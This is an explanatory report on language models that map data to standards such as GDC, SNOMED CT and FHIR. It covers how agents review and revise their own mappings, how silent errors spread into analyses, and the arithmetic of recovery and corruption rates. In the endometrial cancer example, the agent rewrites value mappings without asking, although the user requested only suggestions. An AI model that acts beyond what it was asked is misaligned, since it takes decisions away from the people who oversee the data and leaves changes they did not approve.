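# Human oversight of data mappings made by language models: when self-correction helps and when it introduces silent errors

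## What data mappings are and how a model comes to check its own

A data mapping links an item in a source dataset (a column, a recorded value or a term) to the corresponding item in a target, either another dataset or a shared standard. The target may be a schema, which lists the fields a dataset can have and what each can contain, or a vocabulary of agreed terms. Researchers, hospitals and companies map data so they can combine and analyse records that different people collected in different ways. Mapping is part of "data harmonization", the wider job of making datasets comparable.

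*BDIViz* (Wu, Turakhia and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis that pooled ten cancer studies with a total of 569 columns. The researchers first mapped the studies to the Genomic Data Commons (GDC), a US National Cancer Institute standard with more than 700 fields. There were over 383,000 possible pairs of columns and fields, and the mapping took several months. Language models can now do much of this matching. Several recent systems also have the model check the mappings and repair those that look wrong.

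### Columns, values and concepts

Schema matching means deciding which source column corresponds to which target field. *Interactive Data Harmonization with LLM Agents* (Santos and Lopez, 2025) takes its main example from two studies of endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb. The same research consortium produced both datasets, but one has a column called Histologic_Grade_FIGO and the other calls it Histologic_grade. GDC calls the equivalent field tumor_grade. FIGO is the international gynaecology federation whose system doctors use to grade and stage these tumours. A schema match records that the three names refer to the same thing.

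The values in the columns still differ. One study records "FIGO grade 2", the other records "G2 Moderately differentiated", and GDC accepts "G2". Value mapping means choosing which permitted target value represents each source value. Numbers can also need mapping. BDI-Kit's *Getting Started*, the tutorial for an open-source library of harmonization tools, converts ages from years to days before storing them as age_at_diagnosis, so a patient aged 64 gets the value 23,376.

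Concept mapping assigns a code from a controlled vocabulary to a local term. Hospitals widely use the vocabularies SNOMED CT, for clinical terms in general, and LOINC, for laboratory tests and other measurements. Duke University's *Auto-EHRmonize* (2026), a software package for the charts where staff log patients' measurements, gives a simple example: "HR", "Pulse" and "Heart rate BPM" should all map to one reference term.

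An error in matching columns carries over into matching their values. In an older version of the BDI-Kit tutorial, the matching algorithm pairs Histologic_type, the type of tumour, with a GDC field called dysplasia_type. The value matcher therefore searches the wrong list of values. It finds no match for most patients and maps "Carcinosarcoma" to "Esophageal Mucosa Columnar Dysplasia", a condition of the gullet, even though the dataset is about the womb.

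Some choices also depend on facts that neither table contains. Santos and Lopez give the example of a source value "NA", which could become "Not Reported" or "Unknown" in the target. The right answer may depend on how the study collected its data, and a model that sees only the two tables can't find that out.

### The agent loop

Conventional matching software, which predates language models, compares the names and contents of columns, gives each pair a similarity score and produces a list for a person to read. Harmonia, the prototype that Santos and Lopez built, has a language model read the list before a person does. Harmonia is an agent, meaning a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results.

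The model starts from a prompt that contains the user's request, a description of each tool and some guidance on when to ask for help. It responds with an instruction to run one tool, with the settings filled in. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the output to the next prompt. The model then responds with another tool instruction, a question for the user or a final answer. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

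Harmonia's tools come from BDI-Kit. The function match_schema proposes a target field for each source column, and top_matches lists the best alternatives for a single column. match_values pairs recorded values with permitted ones, and materialize_mapping writes out the converted table. The model writes its own code when no tool fits.

The model itself checks the matches in this loop, without a separate checking program. It receives the list from match_schema and can then keep a match, change it or ask the user. Santos and Lopez justify this design partly by cost, since fast algorithms do most of the work and the model handles the cases they get wrong. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, places Harmonia among systems in which an agent plans the use of ready-made tools, and notes that repeated rounds of reasoning add delay and maintenance.

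In other systems, the model reviews its own matches. *SINT-Flow* (2026) uses a language model to match columns between two tables at a time, then runs a review loop while it groups the matched columns. If the model has matched column A to column B, and B to other columns, the loop checks whether A also fits at least one of those other columns. If A and B are already in different groups, the model decides whether to merge the groups. This check can expose a contradiction between two matches, but it could miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

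### The endometrial cancer example

In the demonstration Santos and Lopez walk through, the user loads eleven columns from one of the endometrial studies and asks the agent to match them to GDC with a named algorithm and "fix any results that don't look correct". The agent runs match_schema and reads the eleven matches.

| Source column | Algorithm's match | Agent's response | What happened next |
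|---|---|---|---|
| Histologic_type | roots | Questioned it and proposed primary_diagnosis | The user agreed |
| Tumor_Size_cm | tumor_depth_measurement | Kept it | The user objected, and the agent found tumor_largest_dimension_diameter |
| Age | age_at_onset | Kept it | Nobody objected |
| Country | country_of_birth | Kept it | Nobody objected |

The first repair went as the designers intended. A tumour type has no obvious connection with a field called "roots", so the mismatch is visible from the names alone. The agent called top_matches to get ten alternatives, picked primary_diagnosis and asked the user to confirm. It then printed a table with a "Corrected?" column, marked "Yes" for this match and "No" for the other ten.

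The agent also did well on the values. The user had asked for value mappings and for suggestions if there were errors. The agent ran match_values, whose default method scores two strings by the short runs of characters they share. This method paired stage "II" with "Stage III", and all three tumour grades, including the highest, with "Low Grade". The agent looked up the values GDC permits and changed the entries to "Stage II", "G1", "G2" and "G3". It made these changes without asking, although it had asked about Histologic_type and the user had requested only suggestions.

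The agent handled Tumor_Size_cm less well, keeping a match to the field for tumour depth. The match looks reasonable from the names alone, because depth is one of a tumour's dimensions. But GDC's *clinical data table*, the official list of fields, has separate entries for depth, length, width and largest diameter. The user, a domain expert who knew the standard, suspected that a better field existed and asked for an alternative. The agent then called top_matches, the same tool it had used for Histologic_type, and found tumor_largest_dimension_diameter. The tool had been available from the start, but the agent had no reason to call it until the user asked.

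After that exchange, Santos and Lopez treat all eleven columns as correctly matched and move on to the values. But matching Age to age_at_onset is probably a second error, which the expert also missed. GDC lists "age at onset" under Exposure, next to fields about smoking, alcohol and asbestos, while "age at diagnosis" is a required field under Diagnosis. BDI-Kit's tutorial, which uses the same study, maps Age to age_at_diagnosis. GDC's list gives names and categories without definitions, so this evidence is not conclusive.

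It is harder to tell whether the match for Country is right, because GDC has one field for country of birth and another for country of residence at enrolment, and the source column's name fits either. The column's values (United States, Ukraine, Poland and "Other_specify") don't settle which is meant, and the tutorial prints them without defining the column. *BDI-Kit Demo* (Lopez, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches Country to Participant_country, a column in a later endometrial study, but that name is just as vague. The match is right if the researchers asked patients where they were born, and wrong if they recorded where patients lived or where they joined the study. Only the original study's documentation could settle this, and until someone checks it, the match is better described as unverified than as an error. The agent's "No" under "Corrected?" doesn't show this uncertainty.

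Santos and Lopez report that the model typically found and fixed wrong mappings in their experiments but "occasionally failed to do so", even with the same prompts. They give no rates. They add that tables with many columns produce long chat histories, and that the model may lose earlier information once a history exceeds the amount of text it can process at once. Models have improved a great deal since this work appeared in 2025, so it is better evidence of where errors go unnoticed than of how many a current model would miss.

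### Where the evidence for a correction comes from

A model self-corrects when it reviews and revises its own output or the output of tools it called. Self-correction is intrinsic when the model receives no new evidence and relies on what is already in its context and what it learned in training. External feedback is evidence from outside the model, such as a vocabulary lookup, a schema rule, the result of running code, or a person's answer.

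Harmonia uses intrinsic judgement to notice errors and external feedback to repair them. The model reads a list of matches and decides which ones seem wrong, then uses ranked alternatives or a list of permitted values to correct them. It therefore gets this evidence only for matches it already suspects. The model ran a lookup for "Roots" because it looked wrong, but the depth field looked fine and received no external feedback until a person intervened. A system could instead fetch alternatives for every column, even when the first match looks right, but this would require more tool calls and give the model more text to read.

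This arrangement tends to leave behind silent errors. A silent error is a wrong mapping that is well formed, passes the automatic checks and raises no warning. Whether an error is silent therefore depends partly on which checks a process runs.

BDI-Kit's tutorial contains the same stage error that Harmonia caught, but here no model reviews the output. The value matcher pairs "II" with "Stage III", and the tutorial later corrects several other mappings by hand but not this one. In the finished table, two patients whose source records give stage II appear with stage III, a more advanced cancer. A check against the vocabulary would accept the error because "Stage III" is a value GDC permits in that column. The similarity score doesn't reveal the error either, since the wrong match scores 0.686, higher than the correct matches for stages IB (0.651) and IA (0.591). A cut-off strict enough to reject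 the error would also reject those two correct matches. The tutorial prints the original data directly below the finished table "for comparison", and both patients' rows are visible in each.

Corrections made by people can disappear just as silently. In the older version of the tutorial, the author specifies by hand that "Endometrioid" should become "Endometrioid carcinoma", but the final table has the algorithm's suggestion, "Endometrioid adenoma, NOS". An adenoma is a benign tumour, whereas a carcinoma is malignant. In the newer version, the final table has the author's value.

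### Repairing automatically or leaving the decision to people

People who build these systems disagree about how much the model should do alone. The argument for automatic repair is that few experts know both tumour pathology and the GDC schema, and they shouldn't have to spend their time confirming that Gender matches gender. Santos and Lopez want an agent that asks questions only when it must, so that it doesn't burden the user. In their design, the user makes the decisions that need outside knowledge and the agent handles most of the rest.

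Recent results give this position some support. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with human data engineers on several integration tasks. The model received a description of each target field and matched each source dataset in a single call. Both the model and the engineers found all 67 column correspondences. An expert reviewing those matches would have found nothing to fix, so the result doesn't test whether a second pass is useful. The task was also smaller than the biomedical ones. *BDIViz in Action* (2026) describes matching one endometrial dataset with 179 columns to a GDC schema of 736 fields, many of them similar to each other.

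A large part of the case for leaving decisions to people is that some attributes are hard to tell apart. Wu and colleagues give the example of age_at_diagnosis and age_at_index, which even experts find difficult to distinguish, and warn that harmonization errors can distort scientific and clinical conclusions. They argue that users have to validate matches because no single matching method does well on all datasets. Their tool, BDIViz, combines several matchers, displays the candidates as a heatmap and has a language model explain them, while the expert accepts or rejects each one. In their study with twelve experts, the tool cut completion time by more than 14% and improved accuracy by 50% against a baseline workflow. This is good evidence for assistance over the baseline, but the study didn't test whether assisted experts do better than automatic repair.

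Some designs fall in between. *BDIViz in Action* describes a version of the tool that accepts high-confidence candidates automatically so that curators can concentrate on the ambiguous ones. This saves time to the extent that high-confidence candidates are correct, and they aren't always. Lopez and colleagues show a value match that their researcher had to correct even though it had the maximum similarity score of 1.0. Their conversational agent changes matches by itself, but it labels them "AI-corrected" and lets the user accept, modify or reject them.

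The two sides have common ground, since VIDA Lab at NYU develops both BDIViz and Harmonia on the same BDI-Kit library, and both tools keep a person in the process. They differ in how they treat a mapping that nobody examines. Under automatic repair, the model's answer goes into the final table. If people have to approve each match, the mapping remains a proposal, and the project waits or goes ahead without that column. Automatic repair risks silent errors, while mandatory approval takes up experts' time, and which is worse depends on what the data are for.

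It also depends on how often the model's revisions fix wrong mappings and how often they introduce errors into correct ones. The Harmonia demonstration measures neither. Its user read an eleven-row table, caught one bad match and probably missed another. The same user would probably not do better with all 179 columns on the screen.

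## How a wrong mapping goes unnoticed and what it does to the data

Someone with 179 column matches to read will probably spend most of the time on those that look odd, so the mistakes most likely to get through are the ones that look ordinary. Published error analyses show several forms of these silent errors.

### Neighbouring codes and similar fields

Clinical vocabularies contain many codes with nearly the same meaning, so a wrong code is often close to the right one. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, tested a system that assigns SNOMED CT codes to Thai doctors' notes. A language model picks out the medical terms, and smaller search models rank the candidate codes. For the Thai phrase meaning "cannot sleep", the system assigned "insomnia", although SNOMED CT has a more specific code for the symptom. A researcher who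 then counted patients with insomnia would include people whose notes only mention trouble sleeping. The models also typically left out "child C" from "Alcoholic cirrhosis child C", losing the detail that the patient is in the most severe class of liver disease.

SNOMED CT arranges its codes in a hierarchy, so the researchers could score the output twice. The strict score required the experts' exact code, while the looser one also accepted closely related codes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, got 46.5% of the codes right on the strict score and 57.0% on the looser one, so about a tenth were near misses. Some codes marked wrong on the strict score were valid. The NIHSS, a stroke severity scale, appears in two branches of SNOMED CT, and the reference standard accepted only one.

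How much a small mapping error matters depends on how the data are used. *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, which tests an agent that maps laboratory terms, counts whole blood in place of plasma as a minor error, and blood in place of urine, or the wrong substance, as a major one. With the best models, major errors were below 9% on an English dataset and below 12% on a Chinese one.

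Models can also confuse similar columns, as probably happened with age at onset and age at diagnosis in the endometrial cancer example. Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026) examined this kind of error in detail in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*. They asked models to map 65 columns of hospital data to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into "resources", such as Patient or Encounter (a visit or hospital stay), and each resource has its own attributes. The column intime, for example, records when a patient entered a care unit and belongs in the attribute for the start of that period. The researchers give the attribute for the end of the period as an example of a wrong answer. Both attributes hold a date and time, so a format check accepts either.

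They ran the test with full documentation, and again after removing the table names and descriptions and shuffling the columns together. The table gives the average number of errors per run for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, after it reviewed its own answers once.

| Type of error | What it means | Full documentation | Reduced documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal attribute confusion | Usually the right part of the record but the wrong field | 11.8 | 3.9 |
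| Resource confusion | The wrong kind of record | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Specificity | A field that is too general | 0.2 | 0 |
| No mapping | No usable answer | 0 | 0.1 |

With good documentation, GPT-4o nearly always found the right resource but sometimes chose the wrong field inside it. Without the documentation, it mostly chose the wrong resource. The two set-ups also searched for candidate resources differently, so documentation may not explain the whole change. Still, someone checking mappings from a poorly documented source should first check whether each column was mapped to the right resource.

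These counts may be too low for a process that keeps one answer per column, because the model gave three answers for each column and the researchers marked the column correct if any of them matched the reference.

Language models seem to mismatch dates and identifiers especially often. *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* reports 314 errors in 2,583 matches between health data models, or about 12%. The fields the language models most often got wrong include procedure dates, provider identifiers and facility codes. They may have mixed these up because most clinical tables contain a date and several identifiers.

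### Units, numbers and missing values

A column can be mapped to the right field and still contain the wrong numbers. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in a database of crystal properties that the team extracted from scientific papers using software that includes a language model. An early version of the software changed the unit label without converting the number. In the cancer data, the same fault would record a 64-year-old patient as 64 days old, and a range check that allows for infants would accept that age.

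Conversions can also go wrong when two parts of a process share the work. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026), a model reads values from graphs in physics papers. One graph plotted a squared quantity, so the process had to take a square root. If the model and the software that stored the results both took the root, or neither did, a correct reading ended up wrong by a factor of about 100 million. After the developers ensured that the conversion happened exactly once, the values from the same paper were within about 10%.

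Anyone who plotted the data would probably notice an error that large. Errors by a smaller factor are harder to see. Manoj and colleagues point out that two common notations for the same crystal property differ by a factor of exactly two, so a value copied from one to the other without conversion still looks reasonable.

Their software also dropped qualifying words, which turned incomplete information into exact numbers in the database. It stored "below 50 K" as exactly 50 K, and recorded a film described as "partially relaxed" as having 0% strain.

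Missing values cause a similar problem, since survey files often record them as numbers. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had eight models prepare variables from a long-running study of young people in England, and compared the results with experienced researchers' versions. One model, Ministral 3 14B, labelled a set of missing incomes "1" instead of the correct "-1". The script ran without warnings and the variable looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the researchers' version exposed the error.

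Even the best model in that test, Gemma 4 31B, had trouble with missing values. About 86% of the variables it produced met the accuracy threshold. This rose to 94% when Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, so more than half of the model's failures came from how it coded them.

### Matches forced where none exists

Sometimes the target has no equivalent for the source item, and the item should stay unmapped. The Thai system had no way to do this. It mapped lingzhi, a medicinal fungus, to "Mushroom", and the croup score, which measures the severity of a childhood breathing illness, to the general code "Assessment scale". Tangchitnob and colleagues recommend a "no match" option for this reason.

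A forced match can be factually correct and still mislead people who search the coded data. Lingzhi is a mushroom, but if it is coded as one, someone searching for herbal medicines would miss it, and someone searching for mushrooms would find a medicine among the foods.

GPT-4o almost never left a column unmapped in the FHIR study, even when its answer was wrong. The researchers tested only columns that had a reference mapping, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often the model would force a match for a column that has no equivalent in the target. A real dataset is likely to contain such columns, and a test set for a mapping process should include some.

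Other matches are possible but lose information. *The Code Says 999999*, a chapter on using language models to clean survey data, gives the example of three surveys that measure household income. One records annual income before tax in dollars, another monthly income after tax in cents, and the third uses bands such as $25,000 to $49,999. A model might replace each band with its midpoint without noting the change, which would make the combined column look equally precise for all three surveys. The chapter warns that a model will propose a mapping for every field without identifying which mappings lose information or can't work, though it gives no error rates.

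### What automatic correction adds

A survey response had the industry code 999999, but the respondent had written "I fix toilets and sinks in people's houses". A model can improve the data by replacing that code with 238220, for plumbing contractors. Another respondent might write only "I do construction work", which fits half a dozen codes. If the model picks one of them, the resulting code looks as reliable as the plumber's.

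The code 999999 is useless for analysis, but a reviewer can see from it that something is wrong. Suppose 1,000 records have that code and a model recodes them all, 900 correctly. The dataset gains 900 usable records, but the other 100 now contain silent errors, which nobody can find by looking at the codes. Before the recoding, an analyst could have excluded all 1,000. Recoding may still be worthwhile, since excluding records can itself distort the results if some industries give bad codes more often than others.

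Developers face a similar trade-off when they choose an output format. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested small models that turn customers' orders into structured records. In one format, software could almost always read a Qwen model's output. The model got 85.8% of orders exactly right and 10.3% silently wrong, and the remaining 4% or so failed visibly. A second format produced more failures that the software could detect, and its silent error rate was 4.5%. The experiment didn't involve correction, but it shows why a low rate of visible failures is poor evidence of accuracy.

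More self-review doesn't necessarily make errors easier to notice. In the FHIR study, GPT-4o averaged 12.6 errors per run after a single self-review. When several review prompts each reassessed the first answer and a final prompt combined the results, it averaged 24.4. Only 0.2 of those were unmapped columns, so a person who checked only for unmapped columns would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

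Correction can also destroy the evidence needed to find an error. Manoj and colleagues used an early step to repair the spacing in extracted text, but it split words and chemical formulas. The formula for barium titanate became "Ba Ti O", and every later step worked from the damaged text. A table can also lose this evidence if the corrected value overwrites the recorded one, because a reviewer who sees only "238220" has no reason to ask what was there before.

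### From wrong mappings to wrong rows

People often report mapping accuracy as the share of mappings that are correct. The share of data mapped correctly can be very different, because some values occur much more often than others.

Suppose a hypothetical table lists 10,000 cancer patients from two hospitals. Staff have recorded tumour stage in 40 different ways, including "II", "Stage 2" and "stage iii", so the table needs 40 value mappings. Thirty-nine are right, but the other maps "II" to "Stage III", the same error that the BDI-Kit tutorial contains. The mapping error rate is 2.5%, but "II" appears in 2,000 rows, so 20% of the patients are now recorded with the wrong stage.

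The share of wrong rows is the sum of the shares of rows that contain each wrongly mapped value. If the error had affected a spelling that appears in only three rows, the mapping error rate would still be 2.5%, but only 0.03% of rows would be wrong.

Suppose a researcher compares how many patients at each hospital have advanced cancer (stage III or IV). The hospitals have identical patients, but staff at Hospital A always write "II" for stage II, while most staff at Hospital B write "Stage 2".

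| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| True stage II | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Recorded as "II" | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| True stage III or IV | 1,500 (30%) | 1,500 (30%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Stage III or IV after mapping | 3,100 (62%) | 1,900 (38%) | 5,000 (50%) |

The researcher would find a gap of 24 percentage points between two hospitals that don't differ. Hospital A uses the wrongly mapped value for 32% of patients and B uses it for 8%, and the false gap equals the difference. If both had used "II" for 20% of patients, both would show 50% with advanced cancer. That level would be wrong, but the comparison between the hospitals would still be right.

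This sort of imbalance is likely in harmonized data, because the datasets need mapping only where different groups recorded things differently. A wrong value mapping will often affect one hospital, country or survey year much more than another, and an analyst could easily mistake the result for a real difference.

A wrong mapping can matter even when it affects few rows. A spelling that appears in three rows hardly affects an average, but those rows might be all the known cases of a rare tumour. Errors also matter more when an analysis looks for extremes. In a simulated dataset of material properties, Manoj and colleagues found that 89% of the twenty largest values were errors before cleaning, so a search for the best material would mostly have returned errors.

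### Reusing a saved mapping

A team usually saves the mappings it has approved and applies them to the next dataset. This saves work and keeps the data consistent, but it also repeats any error. If the two hospitals reuse their 40 mappings each year, every new stage II patient recorded as "II" will be relabeled as stage III. The same error can also affect a larger share of patients in a new dataset. A third hospital might write "II" for half its patients, and all of them would be relabeled as stage III, although the saved file would still have only one error in 40.

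Collecting more data doesn't fix the errors caused by a wrong mapping. Manoj and colleagues distinguish random errors, which correct values from other sources can outnumber, from systematic errors, which repeat and can become the majority. A wrong mapping that has been saved produces systematic errors. It can also make a check between years misleading, because both years contain the same mistake and therefore agree.

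The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) assigned some people the wrong occupation codes, an error that ONS (2022) traced to the introduction of a new job classification. In the index that links job descriptions to codes, for example, two entries read "accountant, financial, coal mine" and differ only by the extra word "qualified". The coding process mishandled this kind of additional information, so some people were coded to a neighbouring occupation. The fault affected data collected from January 2021 to September 2022. ONS announced it in July 2022, about 18 months after the first affected data were collected.

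The errors affected detailed occupation codes more than broad groups. ONS classed 209 of the 412 detailed codes as potentially highly affected, though it thought most respondents probably had the right code. For the broadest occupation groups, it estimated net changes of between -0.2% and 0.3%, because the wrong code was usually for a similar job. Researchers could still use the data to study professionals as a whole, but perhaps not to study a single occupation.

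One advantage of a shared mapping is that correcting it once can repair every dataset that used it, provided the team has kept the original values. ONS planned to recode the affected records using both software and clerical work. It scheduled the revised data for July 2023 after postponing the release twice for further analysis and quality checks (ONS, 2023).

### Published results that changed

Similar errors have forced changes to the results of several journal papers. In one trial, a hospital programme for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, appeared to keep patients out of hospital. According to the retraction notice quoted in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), the researchers had swapped the two groups when recoding them from "1, 2" to "0, 1". NEJM Journal Watch gives the corrected figures. Retraction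 Watch describes two further cases in *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015) and *‘Coding’ errors prompt retraction of paper on long COVID in kids*.

| Study | What went wrong | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD trial | Swapped codes for the two groups | Fewer hospital and emergency visits with the programme | 1.4 visits per patient with the programme, 0.7 without |
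| Illness and divorce | People who left the study coded as divorced | 32% of marriages ended in divorce | 6% |
| Long COVID in children | Missing data coded as no symptoms, among other errors | 0.4% of children affected | 1.4% |

The long COVID figures rest on very few cases, one child in the original analysis and four in the corrected one. The retraction notice also lists a mistaken date cut-off, so the missing-data error may not account for the whole change. The effect of the error is clearer in the other two cases. A single coding error reversed the result of the COPD trial. Another removed most of the divorce study's main finding, that a wife's illness raised the risk of divorce while a husband's didn't. After correction, that difference remained only for heart problems.

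The COPD researchers had tested their data, but the tests showed the group variable without its labels, so nothing looked wrong. Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) describes how outside researchers tried to replicate the divorce study and couldn't understand why their estimate of divorce was so much lower. The authors sent them the file that documented each step of the analysis, and the outside researchers found the error there. The journal's editor suspected that such errors were fairly common and that most went undetected.

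None of these accounts, including the ones from ONS, mentions a language model. That is weak evidence that models' mappings are safe, because models have only recently started making them and such errors can go unnoticed for years.

The benchmark by Nixon and colleagues provides the nearest example with a model. They ran the same regressions on the correct data and on the models' versions. In the correct data, the difference in income at age 32 between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else was -£38.60. Ministral's miscoded missing values hid this difference, changing it to +£10.60 with a margin of error that included zero. They also produced apparently strong evidence of a difference between White and Black African participants, which went from £54, with a margin of error that included zero, to £165, with one that didn't. Ministral was the weakest of the seven models that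 produced usable data. Gemma's data gave the correct result in all six regressions, even though about 14% of its variables had failed the accuracy test.

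## Deciding whether to let the model revise its mappings

When a model reviews its own mappings, it usually corrects some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. Whether accuracy rises depends on the recovery rate, the corruption rate and what share of the mappings were right to begin with. The same review can raise accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another just because more of the second dataset's initial mappings were right.

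### The arithmetic of a revision

Let a be the initial accuracy, meaning the share of mappings that are right before the revision. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of wrong mappings that the revision makes right, and c the corruption rate, the share of right mappings that it makes wrong. Wrong mappings make up 1 − a of the total, so the revision adds (1 − a) × r to the accuracy. Right mappings make up a, so it takes away a × c. This gives:

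change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × c

Suppose a model revises 1,000 mappings with a recovery rate of 35% and a corruption rate of 5%. Revision seems worthwhile because the recovery rate is seven times the corruption rate.

| | Initial accuracy 70% | Initial accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right mappings at the start | 700 | 900 |
| Wrong mappings made right (35%) | 105 | 35 |
| Right mappings made wrong (5%) | 35 | 45 |
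| Right mappings at the end | 770 | 890 |
| Change | +70 | −10 |

If revision breaks 5% of the correct mappings and fixes 35% of the wrong ones, it breaks more than it fixes at 90% initial accuracy, because there are nine correct mappings for every wrong one. At 70%, revision is clearly worthwhile, but it still introduces 35 new errors per 1,000 mappings.

Revision breaks even when (1 − a) × r = a × c, or r / c = a / (1 − a). To break even, the recovery rate has to be 2.3 times the corruption rate at an initial accuracy of 70%, 9 times at 90%, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. Solving for accuracy gives a break-even point of r / (r + c), which is 87.5% in this example. Revision raises accuracy if the initial accuracy is below that point and lowers it if the initial accuracy is above.

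Repeating the review doesn't overcome this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy settles at r / (r + c) wherever it started. In the example, an initial accuracy of 70% rises to 77%, 81% and then 84%, while an initial 90% falls to 89% and then 88%. The paper's predictions closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds on a range of benchmarks.

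The formula counts mappings rather than rows, so one wrong change to the mapping for a common value could outweigh several repairs to rare ones. The rates also apply only to the model, prompt and dataset they were measured on. Rates measured on a difficult dataset may not hold on an easy one, because the few errors left when a model gets 95% right are probably harder to spot.

### How the dispute began

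By 2023, several papers had reported that models improved their answers substantially when asked to reconsider them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced much of the improvement to how those papers ran their tests.

Two of the earlier papers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. This fixes the corruption rate at zero, so accuracy can't fall. With this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round of review, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then to 89.0% after a second round.

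In another paper, the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt had, and the score on a constrained writing task rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

The same thing could easily happen in a mapping project. Suppose the review prompt includes a rule to prefer the most specific code, and the first prompt doesn't. The review may well improve the mappings, but the team could have gotten the same improvement in a single pass by including the rule in the first prompt. A fair test of self-correction gives the model the same information both times.

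### Later gains and losses

The largest recent comparison, Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), covers 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zhang used three benchmarks, though not every model ran on all three. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage of text), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim).

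Zhang also gives full counts for some of the models. The break-even points in this table follow from those counts.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
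| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |

The larger Llama model had almost exactly the rates in the invented example. It recovered 122 wrong answers but corrupted 159 right ones, because it started slightly above its break-even point. The smaller Llama model had the same recovery rate and corrupted a far larger share of its right answers, yet it gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with.

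Part of that gain probably comes from a poor first pass. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the same small Llama model answered 81.6% of a sample of GSM8K questions correctly on its first attempt. A second pass that raises a model's score from 17% to 43% on these problems may be making up for a bad prompt or a tight limit on answer length.

Tie and colleagues present their results from a benchmark called CorrectBench as evidence in favour of self-correction. In one method, the model writes questions to check its answer and then answers them. Averaged over several models, this raised accuracy on six of seven benchmarks. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on five of six when the models had no external tools. The biggest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where one method raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions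 normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The initial average was below that, which may again point to a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult benchmarks. With the question-writing method, the model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At these rates, review raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 84%. Tie and colleagues regard the 7.5% as low, which it is for difficult questions, but a mapping process that started at 90% accuracy would lose 2.7 percentage points if it had the same rates.

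Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for self-correction in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five models on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning problems, expert-level exam questions and three word games. Self-correction raised the models' pooled score on every benchmark.

Initial accuracy helps reconcile these results with Zhang's. On the reasoning and exam questions, four of the five models in the study by Stav and colleagues got between 9.5% and 42% right at first. On BoolQ, where revision did the most harm, the initial scores in Zhang's study ranged from 78% to 91%. A review can improve accuracy much more when the initial score is low. Mapping projects vary, but if a team is considering relying on a model's mappings, their initial accuracy is probably closer to the BoolQ scores.

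Low initial accuracy doesn't guarantee that self-correction will help, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 35% of the multiple-choice reasoning problems right at first. When it reviewed its work, it corrected 12.75% of all the answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so it lost more than a third of its originally correct answers.

### Whether an answer is easy to check

Stav and colleagues argue that self-correction works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Their logic puzzles are an extreme case, in which the model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a long formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these puzzles from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. No model made that kind of change on more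 than 2.1% of the puzzles.

The reasoning benchmark contains many smaller tasks, and the researchers also had two language models rate how easy each one's answers are to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Tasks that needed little reasoning and were hard to verify, such as recommending a film, showed no gain or a loss. Language models produced the ratings, so the correlation is only suggestive.

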